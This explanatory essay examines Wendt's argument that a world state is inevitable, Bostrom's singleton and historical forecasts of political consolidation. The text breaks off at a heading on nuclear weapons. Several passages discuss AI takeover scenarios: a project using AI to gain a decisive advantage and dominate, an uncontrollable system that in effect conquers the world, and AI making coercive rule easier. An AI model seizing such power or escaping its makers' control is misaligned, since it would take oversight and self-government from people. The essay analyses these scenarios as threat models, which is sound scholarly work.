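# World government, singletons and whether AI could end international anarchy

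## What it would mean to end international anarchy

International anarchy is the condition of states that have no authority above them that can coerce them. Courts and police can settle a dispute within France or Brazil by force, but nobody can do so for a dispute between the two countries. Anarchy in this sense can still be orderly. Governments trade, sign treaties and keep many of them, and some scholars of international relations describe states as a society with its own norms. Philosophers have debated for centuries whether people should accept international anarchy. Some writers now argue that advanced AI will end it, could end it, or should be used to end it.

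The claims that AI will, could or should end international anarchy need different kinds of support. The claim that it will requires a mechanism that keeps working when governments resist it. The claim that it could requires only a feasible path and some idea of who would take it. The claim that it should requires a comparison between the resulting authority and the dangers of going without one. A good argument that AI could end anarchy may therefore not show that it will or should.

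Writers use "world government" for different things, which makes it harder to say what ending international anarchy would mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) describes it as the idea of all humankind under one common political authority. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), an essay in the journal *Ethics & International Affairs*, also uses the term for "global governance", a much softer arrangement in which international agencies have more powers than they do now. So someone who predicts world government may be predicting either a global sovereign or a stronger World Trade Organization.

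### Anarchy, hierarchy and sovereignty

Hierarchy is a relation in which one party has recognised authority to command another on some or all matters. Sovereignty is the exclusive right to make and enforce law in a territory. A fully sovereign state has recognised authority to command its own population and is subject to no higher authority.

Few states are sovereign in that pure sense. The world as a whole can lack a ruler while some states take direction from others. In *Escape from the State of Nature*, Lake (2007) criticised his fellow political scientists for wrongly inferring that every relationship between states must be anarchic because the system as a whole is. He measured hierarchy between states on two scales, one for security and one for economic relations, and compared defence budgets across many countries. States in hierarchical relationships spent significantly less on defence,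 relative to the size of their economies, than states outside them. Lake concluded that they "appear to" trade some of their sovereignty for protection. In a book on the subject, he placed colonies and modern alliances on the same spectrum, according to how much sovereignty the weaker party gives up.

If sovereignty can be divided, anarchy can end in one matter and persist in others. A common authority is any body above states that can bind them in at least one matter. A global inspectorate that could force its way into any weapons plant but had no other power would be a common authority, though far short of a world state. States would still have no authority above them in disputes over borders, fishing or debt.

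Anarchy and hierarchy are not exact opposites either. A conqueror whom everyone obeys out of fear has ended anarchy, because someone above the states can now coerce them. But hierarchy in the strict sense also requires the states to recognize the conqueror's right to command, and they may never do so.

### World states and singletons

In *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, the political scientist Alexander Wendt (2003) starts from the sociologist Max Weber's definition of a state as an organisation with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence within a society. A world state would have that monopoly over the whole globe. Wendt believes that one is bound to emerge because people and groups will go on struggling until others treat them as subjects with rights.

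Wendt drew four elements from Weber's definition. First, those who control the means of violence must act as one team, not as independent commanders. Second, the people under them must regard the arrangement as right. This is legitimacy in the sociological sense, which means that rulers are widely believed to have the right to rule, whether or not they really have it. Third, these two conditions together give the organisation sovereignty. Fourth, the whole must be able to act as a single agent, with members who think of themselves as a "we". Because legitimacy is required, an armed gang or a despotic empire that rules by force alone does not count as a state, however complete its control. Legitimacy does not have to be democratic, though, and Wendt allows that subjects have accepted monarchies, communist states and even some dictatorships as rightful.

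To get from today's world to a world state, he thinks, three things would have to change:

- **A universal security community.** States stop seeing one another as routine physical threats and expect to settle their disputes peacefully.
- **Universal collective security.** If one of them does attack, the others respond as though the attack were on all of them.
- **Universal supranational authority.** A procedure that world society accepts as legitimate makes binding decisions about organised violence, and states give up their sovereignty at least on matters of security.

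Only the last of these would end anarchy. A world with just a security community and collective security could be extremely peaceful, but Wendt still classes it as anarchic, because each state would be keeping the peace and helping the others by choice and could stop. Under a world state, cooperation would be compulsory.

The features he leaves out matter as much for judging proposals, because critics often attack a world state far more centralised than the one he describes. His world state would not need a single army, since national forces could remain and carry out enforcement under contract, roughly as NATO members might. It would not need one person with the final word, so long as some process of deliberation could reach binding decisions. States could also keep local autonomy in culture, economic policy and ordinary politics.

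Some definitions are stricter than Wendt's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the international lawyer Richard Falk's minimum requirements for a world government: compulsory settlement of all disputes by a third party under law, complete disarmament of states and regions, a global legislature with the means of enforcement, and some centralised leadership. A federation whose members kept their armies would meet Wendt's definition but not Falk's. Looser definitions that don't require a monopoly on force allow the claim, which some scholars have made, that a world state already exists. Wendt knew this and deliberately chose a more demanding definition so that his forecast would not come true too easily.

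The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a broader concept, the singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

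The definition doesn't require the agency to be legitimate or to be any particular kind of thing. A democratic world republic could qualify, as could a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine (an AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work), provided nothing else could threaten the machine or thwart its plans. Bostrom even includes cases with no government, such as a civilisation whose members all come to hold the same basic values. In his view, the common feature of these cases is the ability to solve global coordination problems, such as expensive arms races that continue because no rival can safely stop alone. He added that a singleton could contain a huge variety of people and groups with their own aims, as a liberal democracy does.

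The singleton is the broader notion, and a world state would usually be one, but there are exceptions. Bostrom notes that a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach. A minimal version of Wendt's world state, with authority only over war, might have no control over taxes. Whether it is a singleton then depends on whether it could take control of such things if it chose to, and Bostrom's wording ("the ability to") suggests that an unused power is enough.

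### Six cases

Set against these definitions, six arrangements that come up constantly in the debate sort themselves as follows.

| Case | Does it end anarchy? | Is it a world state? | Is it a singleton? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United Nations today | No. It cannot coerce its strongest members | No | No |
| The European Union | No. It binds its own members in many matters, and nobody else | No. It is regional, and members control their own forces | No |
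| A hegemon (one state far stronger than the rest) | Not for the system as a whole, though some states accept its lead | No | No, as long as others can defy it |
| A world federation | Yes, at least on security | Yes, if it can enforce its decisions on any member | Probably, if it can also stop members from leaving and rearming |
| A world conquest | Yes, for as long as it holds | Only if the conquered come to accept it as rightful | Yes, if the conqueror can prevent revolt |
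| An AI nobody can oppose | Yes, in effect: states lose the last word | Only if people accept its rule as rightful | Yes, if it also controls the major features of the world |

Several of these verdicts are debatable. The United Nations has more formal authority than its row suggests, because the Charter obliges members to carry out the Security Council's decisions. But any of the five permanent members can veto those decisions, so the Council cannot compel the states most able to break the peace.

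Wendt thought the European Union was "already not far" from meeting his requirements on a regional scale, and that a completed version of it, extended worldwide, would be a world state. This seems generous, because the core of his definition is a monopoly on organised violence, which the Union lacked. As *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* pointed out in 2008, member states still made decisions on security and defence, and the Union had no power to stop Britain from joining the invasion of Iraq. The Union is better evidence that states will pool sovereignty over markets and law than that they will give up control of their armies.

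Advocates of hegemony would rather have the United States run the world than any international body, partly because they think American rule could come about with less upheaval. The same essay argues against them by citing the Iraq war, which emboldened hostile governments, made allies doubt American competence and soured the American public on further adventures. The war illustrates how far even a very dominant country was from Bostrom's first power, the ability to prevent any threat to its supremacy, though one war does not prove that no hegemon could do better.

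There are concrete proposals for a world federation. In 1946, for example, Albert Einstein called for a world government with a constitution approved by governments and nations, judicial settlement of conflicts, and sole control of offensive weapons. Such a federation would clearly meet Wendt's test, and it is what most people picture when they hear "world state". The definitions conflict most in the conquest row. If one state conquers all the others, anarchy ends and a singleton may well exist, but on Wendt's account there is no world state until the conquered accept the result. The same would apply to an AI that no one could resist. AI could therefore produce a singleton that hardly anyone regards as a legitimate government.

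### Four routes out of anarchy

These arguments use several terms about AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them at it. An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world.

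*Dominance* is the route on which one state, company or project gains a decisive advantage and imposes its will. In 2005 Bostrom described how an agency with a decisive lead in AI or another powerful technology could use its superiority to keep everyone else from catching up, above all in the technologies on which its security depends. An intelligence explosion might turn a lead of months into one nobody can close, and some writers conclude that the first AGI project could govern the world. The idea that force might have to do what agreement cannot is older than AI. According to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, Bertrand Russell once argued that the nuclear age had made global government immediately necessary and that the only way to get it was war on the Soviet Union.

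*Consent* means that states set up a common authority by agreement. Bostrom thought support for a singleton could grow gradually if the problems that only a singleton can solve became more pressing, and that a catastrophe could speed this up; the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war. AI could contribute as a danger that frightens governments into an agreement, or as a tool that makes the agreement enforceable. Bostrom listed AI, better surveillance and reliable lie detection among the technologies that might help, and cryptography as one that might hinder, because it could make central control harder.

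The agreement need not put anyone in command. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Daniel Deudney considers a top-down world state impractical and proposes instead that states bind themselves to one another through mutual restraints. Whether this would end anarchy depends on what happens to a powerful state that breaks away.

*Convergence on shared values* is the strangest of the four routes. Suppose a moral code tells its followers to favour one another. Once enough people or states follow it and can see who else does, outsiders do better by joining, and the code eventually spreads to everyone. Bostrom counts the result as a singleton if the code is detailed enough to coordinate action worldwide. There may still be no body above the states, so anarchy in the strict sense would continue. Bostrom gave AI no special role in this route.

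The last is *an AI that rules by itself*, without taking orders from a government or company. Bostrom imagined a superintelligent machine that people would hardly notice from day to day, because it only enforced a few background conditions, such as a guarantee of security. He warned against assuming that it would have the faults of large human bureaucracies, like rigidity or a habit of expanding their own powers, though he allowed that some such machines might. This route is closer to dominance than it looks, because if a state wins a decisive strategic advantage using a system it cannot control, the system rather than the state has conquered the world.

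## Testing the argument that a world state is inevitable

Dominance, consent, convergence and rule by an AI are all possible. Wendt makes the stronger claim that world politics will arrive at a world state by one path or another, whether or not anyone intends it. If he is right, forecasters can disagree only about the timing and the route, and governments should follow his advice to stop clinging to their sovereignty and bargain early for good terms in the world state's constitution.

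Wendt qualifies his claim that a world state is inevitable. He expects blockages and reversals along the way, and he allows in a note that an asteroid, a plague or an ecological collapse could stop the process, much as an animal can die before it grows up. In the preprint of January 2003, he guessed that a world state would emerge within 100 years. The article published at the end of that year changed this to "100–200(?) years", with the question mark in the original. He says in both versions that nothing in the argument depends on the guess. That is true, but it also means that no delay, however long, could count as evidence against the argument.

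Wendt was still building on the article more than a decade later in *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary* (2015). According to *The World's Constitution* (Webb, 2025), some observers also treat a world state as inevitable, because global problems are so urgent. They foresee a technocratic scaling up, whereas Wendt describes a process driven by conflict.

### The argument in seven premises

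Wendt spreads his case over some fifty pages and does not number its steps. Reduced to its working parts, it goes roughly like this:

1. People and groups want recognition as well as physical safety. They want others to treat them as subjects with rights.
2. An order that withholds equal recognition from some of its members is unstable in the long run, because those members will struggle against it.
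3. Under anarchy, states can use violence in this struggle, and their fear of one another drives them to build ever more destructive weapons.
4. As war becomes more costly, states find it harder to keep refusing one another recognition, and those that do recognise one another begin to form a common identity.
5. Recognition is secure only if somebody can enforce it, so any arrangement in which states keep the right to make war remains unstable.
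6. A world state that recognises all its members as equals contains nothing that would bring about its own collapse.
7. A system that keeps leaving unstable arrangements will end up in the stable one, unless an outside shock destroys it first.

Therefore a world state is inevitable.

The first five premises, if true, show only that there is pressure towards a world state. The claim that one is inevitable depends on the last two, and simple arithmetic shows how strong they have to be. Suppose that in each century a world state has a chance *w* of forming and a disaster has a chance *d* of ending the process for good. The probability that the world state comes first is then *w*/(*w* + *d*), however long the process takes. With invented values of 20% and 5%, that is 80%, and it reaches 100% only if *d* is zero.

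A world state might also collapse. Wendt considers whether history could cycle between anarchy and world states, and replies that this would require something inside a world state that *necessarily* destroys it. But a modest recurring risk of collapse would be enough. If a world state has a 20% chance of forming in each century of anarchy and a 10% chance of breaking up in each century it exists, then over the very long run the world has one about two thirds of the time. That would still be a striking forecast, but the world would keep moving between anarchy and a world state.

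### Explaining a process by where it ends

Most social scientists explain an event by what came before it. A teleological explanation explains a process by the end it is heading towards, which Aristotle called its final cause. Scientists have distrusted such explanations since the seventeenth century, and Wendt devotes a large part of his article to defending them.

One of Wendt's examples is a puppy growing into a dog. From below, cells divide and respond to their neighbours without any of them having a plan of the whole body, which theorists call self-organisation. From above, the animal's DNA limits which of those changes can persist, and Wendt calls such limits boundary conditions. Self-organisation and boundary conditions together steer growth towards the adult form, without the puppy trying to become a dog or the adult dog acting backwards in time. Development settles at that form,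 and a normal puppy will reach it unless disease or death intervenes.

In world politics, states and individuals take the place of the cells, each reacting to its immediate situation. The boundary conditions are the absence of any enforcer and the beliefs states hold about one another (enemy, rival or friend). The world state corresponds to the adult form. When the behaviour of states or individuals threatens the system, states adopt a new rule to contain it. That rule leaves some other danger uncontained, which leads to another rule, and so on until no such danger is left.

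Many philosophers would say that ordinary physical causes completely explain how a puppy develops, and that appealing to ends adds nothing. Wendt's argument doesn't require settling this dispute, because his conclusion could also rest on ordinary causes if they all pushed the same way. The comparison has a more serious problem. People know that puppies become dogs because they have watched it happen many times, and the DNA that guides a puppy's growth comes from ancestors that grew up. But there is only one world political system, it has no ancestors, and nobody has seen a mature one. Wendt concedes that this makes it hard to know the end-state in advance.

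### The struggle for recognition

The idea that people struggle for recognition comes from G.W.F. Hegel, a German philosopher of the early nineteenth century. Wendt uses "recognising" someone to mean accepting that there are limits on how you may treat them and that you owe them reasons if you overstep those limits. A master who does not recognise a slave can treat him however he likes. Recognition therefore protects people, but Wendt thinks they want it for a deeper reason, which is that their identities depend on other people. For example, nobody can be a teacher without students who treat her as one.

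Wendt distinguishes thin recognition from thick recognition. Thin recognition is legal standing, which is the same for everybody who has it. Thick recognition is respect for what makes a person or group special, such as virtue, success, great-power status or being God's chosen people. Demands for thick recognition have no natural end, so Wendt does not claim that a world state would satisfy them. His argument requires only that people come to pursue them peacefully and under law.

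Mutual recognition also changes whom states see as part of their own group. On Wendt's account, when European states accepted one another's sovereignty in 1648, each became a separate subject with rights, and together they became a society with rules that they were willing to defend against outsiders such as the Ottoman Empire. He relies heavily on this effect because he argues that fear of war alone would not be enough to create a world state, since nuclear powers can deter one another and may prefer a stand-off to giving up their sovereignty.

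Wendt gives two reasons why unequal recognition is unstable. The first is that people who lack something so fundamental obey half-heartedly, so their rulers have to keep paying for coercion. The second comes from Hegel's discussion of the master and the slave. Recognition is valuable only when it comes from someone whose worth you accept. The master thinks the slave has no worth, so the recognition he forces from the slave does not satisfy him.

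The argument from cost is stronger than the argument from esteem, because a slave-owner who wants esteem can get it from other slave-owners, and a great power can get respect from other great powers. Wendt knows that very unequal orders have lasted a long time. People often value their lives above their standing, rebels find it hard to organise, and some people have learned to think that they deserve nothing better. He replies that even these people have an objective interest in recognition that will motivate them once something activates it. He may be right, but both revolt and submission are then consistent with the premise, so it is difficult to say what evidence would refute it.

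### From enemies to fellow citizens

Wendt divides the path to a world state into five stages, each with a weakness that pushes states on to the next. He means them as an order of problems rather than a timetable. The world could skip stages, solve several problems at once, or slide back for a while.

Wendt starts with a *system of states* in which no state recognises any other. States see one another as enemies and accept no limits on what they may do. If one is much stronger, it conquers its neighbour, and a run of such conquests could leave a single state ruling the world. This would be a stable world state at once if the conqueror accepted its victims as full subjects, but otherwise they would eventually break away and recreate anarchy. States of equal strength wear each other out until they see that fighting is pointless and agree to recognise each other. He offers this as a stylised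 account of how Europe reached the Peace of Westphalia in 1648.

The result is a *society of states*, whose members accept one another's sovereignty. They no longer try to wipe each other out, but they still fight limited wars for territory or other gains, and they do not recognise one another's citizens. This stage is unstable because wars grow more expensive as weapons improve, while citizens have less reason to die in them once their country's survival is not at stake. Citizens therefore press their leaders to stop. Wendt does not think this pressure depends on democracy, though democracies may transmit it best. He treats the Second World War as a return to the previous stage and argues that even an Axis victory would have been temporary, since the conquered peoples would have either revolted or won recognition.

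In a *world society*, states settle their disputes without violence, and foreigners count as people with rights. But a revolution can still bring a violent regime to power, and no state has a duty to help the victims. Wendt imagines three countries, A, B and C. A and B are at peace and have stopped fortifying their common border. If C threatens only B, A still has a reason to step in, because if C conquered B, A would have to fortify that border again. Countries that see this and form permanent alliances survive better than others, and the practice spreads.

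Once such alliances take in every state, the result is *collective security*. NATO's survival after the Cold War is one of Wendt's regional examples. But any member could still leave and rearm, and nobody would have the right to stop it. More importantly for Wendt, a state that keeps its sovereignty also keeps the right to decide one day that some group no longer counts and may be killed. He thinks recognition is not real if it depends on the recogniser's goodwill.

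These weaknesses could just as well push states backwards, but Wendt gives three reasons to expect them to move forward into a world state. Memories of past wars make returning to war unattractive. Governments that claim to respect everyone's rights will find it awkward to explain why they refuse to make that commitment binding. And the weak will keep demanding enforceable rights because they have little to lose. He admits that great powers are the obstacle, because they are able to go their own way. But he argues that the weak will acquire weapons that can hurt the strong (he mentions North Korea and al-Qaeda), while smaller states will band together into new rivals. The great powers will then prefer sharing a legal order to living with growing threats.

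The argument is weakest at this last step. The earlier steps bring states benefits fairly soon, such as fewer wars, smaller armies or an ally. In the last step, the strongest countries would have to give up their freedom of action for protection they mostly already have. Wendt says they must choose between recognising others fully and facing ever greater danger, but they could also deter the weak, disarm them or defend against them. His prediction holds only if the means of attack spread faster than the strong can respond.

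He is more convincing when he denies that a world state would be especially vulnerable. He argues that a despotic one would not last, and large democracies already cope with the distance between citizens and government that critics fear in a global one. But he only briefly addresses one serious source of collapse, conflict over the distribution of wealth, which is a common cause of civil conflict. He says in a note that the issue deserves much more attention than he can give it, and that such conflict might complicate and delay a world state but is not a compelling reason to keep sovereignty permanently.

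### Kant's federation and Hegel's many states

Wendt draws on two philosophers who also saw history as moving towards an end through conflict, but neither expected that end to be a world state. Immanuel Kant, writing in the late eighteenth century, expected conflict to produce republics that would stop fighting and form a pacific federation, keeping their sovereignty and staying together by choice. He thought that nobody could enforce political authority across the whole planet, that states would not give up their sovereignty, and that a world state would be despotic. But in an earlier essay he seemed to favour giving the federation powers of enforcement, and his *Perpetual Peace* treats the voluntary version as something of a second best.

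Hegel thought the struggle for recognition would end in a world of many states in which war remains legitimate. He believed this struggle turns self-interested individuals into members of a community, which becomes a state. But he regarded each state as complete in itself. Although states also seek recognition from one another, their struggle does not unite them into anything larger.

Wendt draws on both Hegel and Kant. He agrees with Hegel that a struggle can turn rivals into a "we", but sees no reason why this should happen only within states. He disagrees with Kant that republics at peace with each other would remain egoists. He also thinks both men underestimated technology. Modern weapons and communications make war far more destructive than Hegel supposed, and allow force to be projected over the whole planet, which Kant thought impossible.

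Three thinkers who all gave conflict a constructive role reached three different conclusions. They disagree about whether states can come to identify with one another deeply enough to accept a common enforcer. Neither the claim that history has a direction nor Wendt's defence of teleology settles this question.

### Wendt's three tests

Wendt proposes three kinds of evidence and says that none of them will be decisive. The first is the long historical record, in which hundreds of thousands of independent communities have given way to about 200 states. The trend reversed in the twentieth century, as colonies became independent countries. Wendt replies that this also supports him, because nationalists were fighting for recognition and a larger union is stable only when its members have first won respect as separate peoples. The reply is plausible, but it lets him cite both mergers and break-ups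 in his favour, which makes the number of states a weak test of his theory.

Wendt's second test is existing states, since the same logic should help to explain how they formed and why they held together. Part of the record fits, because many governments won loyalty by extending rights to people who had none. But Wendt notes that much political authority was consolidated through conquest, so recognition often came later, if at all. Existing states have also had outsiders to define themselves against, and a global state would have none. He suggests that its members could define themselves against their own violent past, as Germany does against the Nazi state. That is an ingenious answer, but Germany also has neighbours to define itself against.

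Wendt's third test is to simulate states on a computer, give them simple rules and see whether a world state emerges. He points to the political scientist Lars-Erik Cederman, whose models show that anarchy has tendencies of its own, but acknowledges that Cederman's work is not explicitly teleological and does not deal with recognition. Cederman's 2001 article models the peace among democracies as a Kantian selection process, so it is much closer to Kant's end-state than to Wendt's. Wendt cites no simulation with the features a proper test would need: states that seek recognition, weapons that grow more destructive, and many runs from different starting points to see how often the system settles on something other than a world state.

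### Can states choose otherwise?

Wendt was a leading figure in constructivism, which holds that the interests and identities of states come from their dealings with one another and can therefore change. He had argued that anarchy is what states make of it. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, accused him of abandoning this view. Shannon argued that, for a constructivist, structures shape what people want but people can also change the structures, so a world state is possible but not inevitable. If the outcome is fixed, the struggle that supposedly produces it cannot affect whether a world state emerges.

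In his reply in Shannon and Wendt (2005), Wendt argued that people's choices are real and set the process in motion, but that the process as a whole has a direction no individual's intentions can override. He had said much the same in 2003. On this view, choices decide the path, the speed and how much people suffer on the way. Agents could even speed up the process by believing in its outcome, though he warned that faith in a historical destiny had also inspired Nazism and Bolshevism.

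Wendt is right that free choices can add up to a predictable result. Insurers can forecast next year's car accidents without knowing who will crash, because there are millions of drivers and no single one matters much. But there are only a few great powers, and one nuclear-armed government could block a world state by refusing to join for as long as that government lasts. Shannon's objection is therefore strongest at the last stage, where the outcome Wendt predicts depends on the decisions of perhaps half a dozen governments.

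The political scientist Dillon Stone Tatum raised a different problem in *The Paradox of Path Dependence*, published by E-International Relations. Path dependence means that early and sometimes accidental events can lock people into an arrangement that becomes harder and harder to leave. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which most typists still use because so many people have learned it, although more efficient layouts exist. Scholars can explain afterwards why an institution lasted, but they cannot predict which accident will dislodge it or where it will end up. Tatum objects that Wendt borrows the idea of self-reinforcing feedback from this literature but draws the opposite conclusion, that a world state is inevitable.

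Wendt says that many paths lead to a world state, so unpredictable accidents refute his argument if they can change the outcome, but not if they change only the path. The keyboard shows how an accident might change the outcome, because typists have settled on a stable arrangement that is not the best one available. Sovereignty could be similar. Armies, passports, schools and national loyalties all make it hard to abandon, so a world of fairly peaceful states that deter one another might last indefinitely, even if a world state would serve everyone better.

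A more recent criticism of Wendt's theory draws on the ideas of the British philosopher Michael Oakeshott and the record of the UN Security Council from 2012 to 2022. It starts from the fact that the great powers appealed to the same ideals throughout that decade. In 2012 the General Assembly declared the rule of law the foundation of friendly relations between states. In 2016 Russia and China issued a joint declaration on promoting international law, which stressed sovereign equality and opposed intervention in other states' affairs. Then in February 2022 Russia vetoed a draft resolution, sponsored by 82 states, calling on it to stop attacking Ukraine. The Council referred the matter to the General Assembly over Russia's opposition, with China abstaining. American officials argued that Russia had broken the Charter by voting in its own dispute. President Vladimir Putin answered that the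 United States was the one undermining the Charter, by passing off its own rules as law.

On this view, each side was trying to build a global "we" and defined it partly against the other. The struggle that Wendt expects to produce unity would then be permanent. A decade is too short to establish that, particularly since Wendt allows for reversals and his theory spans centuries. But the episode does bear on how the mechanism works. Russia already had legal recognition and a veto, but Putin also wanted other powers to accept it as one of the founders and guardians of the world order, which Wendt would call thick recognition. Wendt assumes that states making such demands will eventually submit to law, whereas Russia pursued its demand by trying to control what the law meant.

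### Where AI bears on the premises

AI could strengthen the premise that war grows ever more destructive, by speeding up weapons research or by putting dangerous capabilities within reach of small states and terrorist groups. Wendt relies on such a spread to explain why great powers would accept a world state. But if the most capable systems stay with a few governments or companies, the strong will pull further ahead and face less pressure from the weak.

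AI seems to weaken the claim that unequal rule is too hard to sustain. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and informers, whose loyalty can waver. Machines that did their work would make coercion easier, and a conqueror armed with AI might then hold an empire that Wendt expects to fall apart. Like Hegel's master, the conqueror would still receive only empty recognition from his subjects, but this might not matter much to him if he no longer needed their cooperation.

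AI might also make collective security more stable. If it helped inspectors detect secret rearmament early, states would have less reason to fear a member leaving, and so less reason to move on to a world state. This would not address Wendt's other objection, that a sovereign state keeps the right to turn against people it no longer recognises.

The biggest difficulty is that the worst shock to the process could come from within it. Wendt's examples of shocks that could end the process, an asteroid, a plague and an ecological collapse, mostly come from outside politics, but he also says that military competition generates the dangerous technology. A race to build advanced AI could end in a catastrophic war, or in a system that its makers cannot control, before governments had learned to identify with one another. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, military competition raises both *w* and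 *d*, and we cannot tell from Wendt's argument which rises faster.

European states needed decades after 1945 to build even a partial union, although two world wars were fresh in memory. If AI shifted the balance of power within a few years, one side could win, or everyone could lose, long before states formed a shared identity. Wendt would say that a victor who refused to recognise the defeated would only restart the process that leads to a world state.

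## Checking the historical trend and the argument from weapons

Wendt's case relies on two claims that others made before him and that don't depend on his theory of recognition. One is that independent communities have been merging for thousands of years and will continue until only one is left. The other is that weapons have become so destructive that states will have to unite to survive.

### Counting independent communities

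The best-known figures come from the anthropologist Robert Carneiro. *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (Taagepera, 1997) reports his 1978 estimate that the world had fewer than 200,000 independent political units around 9000 BC, and that the number grew with the population to a peak of 600,000 around 1000 BC. In a 2005 lecture, *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, Carneiro instead put the peak at about half a million around 1500 BC, most of them self-governing villages, and the current total at 193.

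Nobody counted prehistoric villages, so any such figure rests on assumptions about the number of people and the size of their groups. For a similar estimate, the political scientist Taagepera assumed a world population of about 14 million around 3200 BC and a typical group territory of about 100 square kilometres, which the group's members could cross on foot in two hours. The land outside Antarctica has room for 1.3 million such territories, with about ten people in each. If groups were ten times larger, there were only a tenth as many. The early numbers could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten, but the direction of the trend is not in doubt.

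United Nations membership gives an idea of how large the twentieth-century reversal was. It grew from 51 states in 1945 to 193 today, mostly because former colonies joined.

A plain count gives Tuvalu the same weight as China, so Taagepera used an "effective number" of states instead, which is one divided by the sum of the squares of each state's share of the world's land. Four states with 45%, 29%, 21% and 5% of the land have an effective number of three. On this measure the world reached a low of 9 in 1925, when Britain ruled about a quarter of the land. The number had risen to 19 by 1990 and reached 24 in 1995, after the Soviet Union broke up. Chase-Dunn and Inoue (2010), in *Accelerating Global State Formation and Global Democracy*, treat decolonisation as a counter-trend within a much longer process of global state formation. That is reasonable on a scale of millennia, but forecasts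 for this century should account for the world having become more fragmented over the last hundred years.

### Turning the trend into a date

If the number of political units falls by a constant percentage each year, the drop from 600,000 in 1000 BC to 193 in 2005 implies a rate of ln(600,000/193) ÷ 3,004, or about 0.27% a year. At that rate the remaining 193 would take another ln(193) ÷ 0.0027 years, or nearly 2,000, to become one, which puts the world state around the year 4000. Starting from Carneiro's later estimate of half a million in 1500 BC moves the date to about 4350. Starting from 60,000 in 1000 BC, in case the 600,000 estimate is ten times too high, moves it to about 4750.

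A constant rate also implies that halving the number of independent political units always takes about 260 years, so the last two states would need as long to merge as 600,000 villages needed to become 300,000. There is no reason to expect two superpowers to merge at that rate.

Carneiro estimated that a world state would form in about 2300. For that to happen, the number of states would have to fall by about 1.8% a year from 2005, nearly seven times the long-run rate. He was more cautious in an interview printed with his lecture, where he called the trend irresistible but said a world state, if it happened, would take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years.

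Other forecasters extrapolated different trends. Chase-Dunn and Inoue report that in 1967 Raoul Naroll gave a world state a 40% chance of emerging by 2125 and a 95% chance by 2750, and that his student Louis Marano predicted a world empire around 3500. In *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data*, Peregrine, Ember and Ember (2004) coded the degree of political integration in 289 archaeological cases. They found that it had followed a quadratic curve for 12,000 years and concluded that a world state would probably exist by 5000.

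The most recent estimates come from a book by Taagepera and the political scientist Miroslav Nemčok. One chapter, *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, projects a single state around 3700 by land area and around 5000 by population. Another, *How Top States Have Become Larger* (2024), extends the growth of the largest state and gives dates of 4400 by area and 5300 by population. At the other extreme, *One World Government by 2150*, an online forum post, extrapolates from the size of the largest election ever held. That record has doubled about every 30 years for five centuries, and if the trend continued it would reach projected world population around 2150.

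| Forecast | What it extends | Date of a single world state |
|---|---|---|
| *One World Government by 2150* | Record number of voters in one election | About 2150 |
| Naroll | The history of large empires | 40% chance by 2125, 95% by 2750 |
| Carneiro | Number of independent units | About 2300 |
| Marano | Area of the largest empire | About 3500 |
| Taagepera | Effective number of states | Between 3800 and 4000 |
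| Taagepera and Nemčok | Effective number of states combined with the size of the largest state | About 4600 |
| Peregrine and colleagues | Political integration in archaeological cases | By 5000 |

The predicted date of a world state varies by about three thousand years depending on the method. Naroll's forecast also depended on there always being at least one state as large as the Soviet Union, which broke up 24 years later. Taagepera was more careful. His data scatter by up to a factor of ten around the fitted line, and the lower edge of that band reaches one state around 2600, so he thought even a brief world state was highly unlikely within six centuries. He also warned that such extrapolations remain speculative until somebody explains what produces the trend.

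The trend also depends on what counts as a unit. The European Union is one unit in trade negotiations but 27 in most decisions about war. Power can rest on armies, money or religious authority, and these can unify at different times. The world might have a single market and a single body of commercial law centuries before it had a single army, and a curve that ends at "one" doesn't show which of them would be unified.

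### What made communities merge

Carneiro argued that states arose from war in places where the losers could not leave. He had lived among the Kuikuru in central Brazil, whose village of about 145 people governed itself although its farming was more productive than that of the Inca empire. In the Amazon forest, a defeated village could move and plant elsewhere. In the river valleys of coastal Peru, hemmed in by desert, mountains and sea, a defeated village had to stay and submit, so villages grew into chiefdoms and chiefdoms into states. The Nile and the Valley of Mexico fit the same pattern.

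Carneiro's theory implies that the whole planet now resembles a Peruvian valley, because there is no unclaimed land to flee to. But the theory is about conquest, and he insisted that societies never give up their sovereignty voluntarily. If war between great powers has become too dangerous, then conquest, which reduced half a million communities to 200, may no longer be able to unite those powers.

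Conquest was already failing in modern Europe. Chase-Dunn and Inoue point out that Napoleonic France and twentieth-century Germany both tried to conquer the other leading states, and that coalitions led by Britain or the United States stopped them. They also consider an objection to a world state from theories of social evolution, which hold that people cooperate in large groups because groups that cooperate beat groups that don't. On this view, a state with no rivals would slowly fill up with free riders and fall apart. Chase-Dunn and Inoue reply that internal pressures, such as population growth, class conflict and fiscal crises, also build states. That answers the claim that a world state is impossible, but no state in the historical record has been without outside rivals.

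Slow communications have also limited the size of empires. Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *More People and Yet Fewer States*, divide the growth of empires into three phases, each triggered by faster messages: the ages of runners, riders and engineers. The Persian empire of the sixth century BC, for instance, used relay stations and learned to delegate power to governors without letting them become independent princes. Another such phase could change every date in the table. AI that cheaply monitored and administered distant territory might start one, though the British and Soviet empires broke up despite better communications. Larger empires have not lasted longer, either. Taagepera found that the median large state stays above half its peak size for about 130 years, and that this has not changed in 5,000 years.

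### The argument from nuclear weapons

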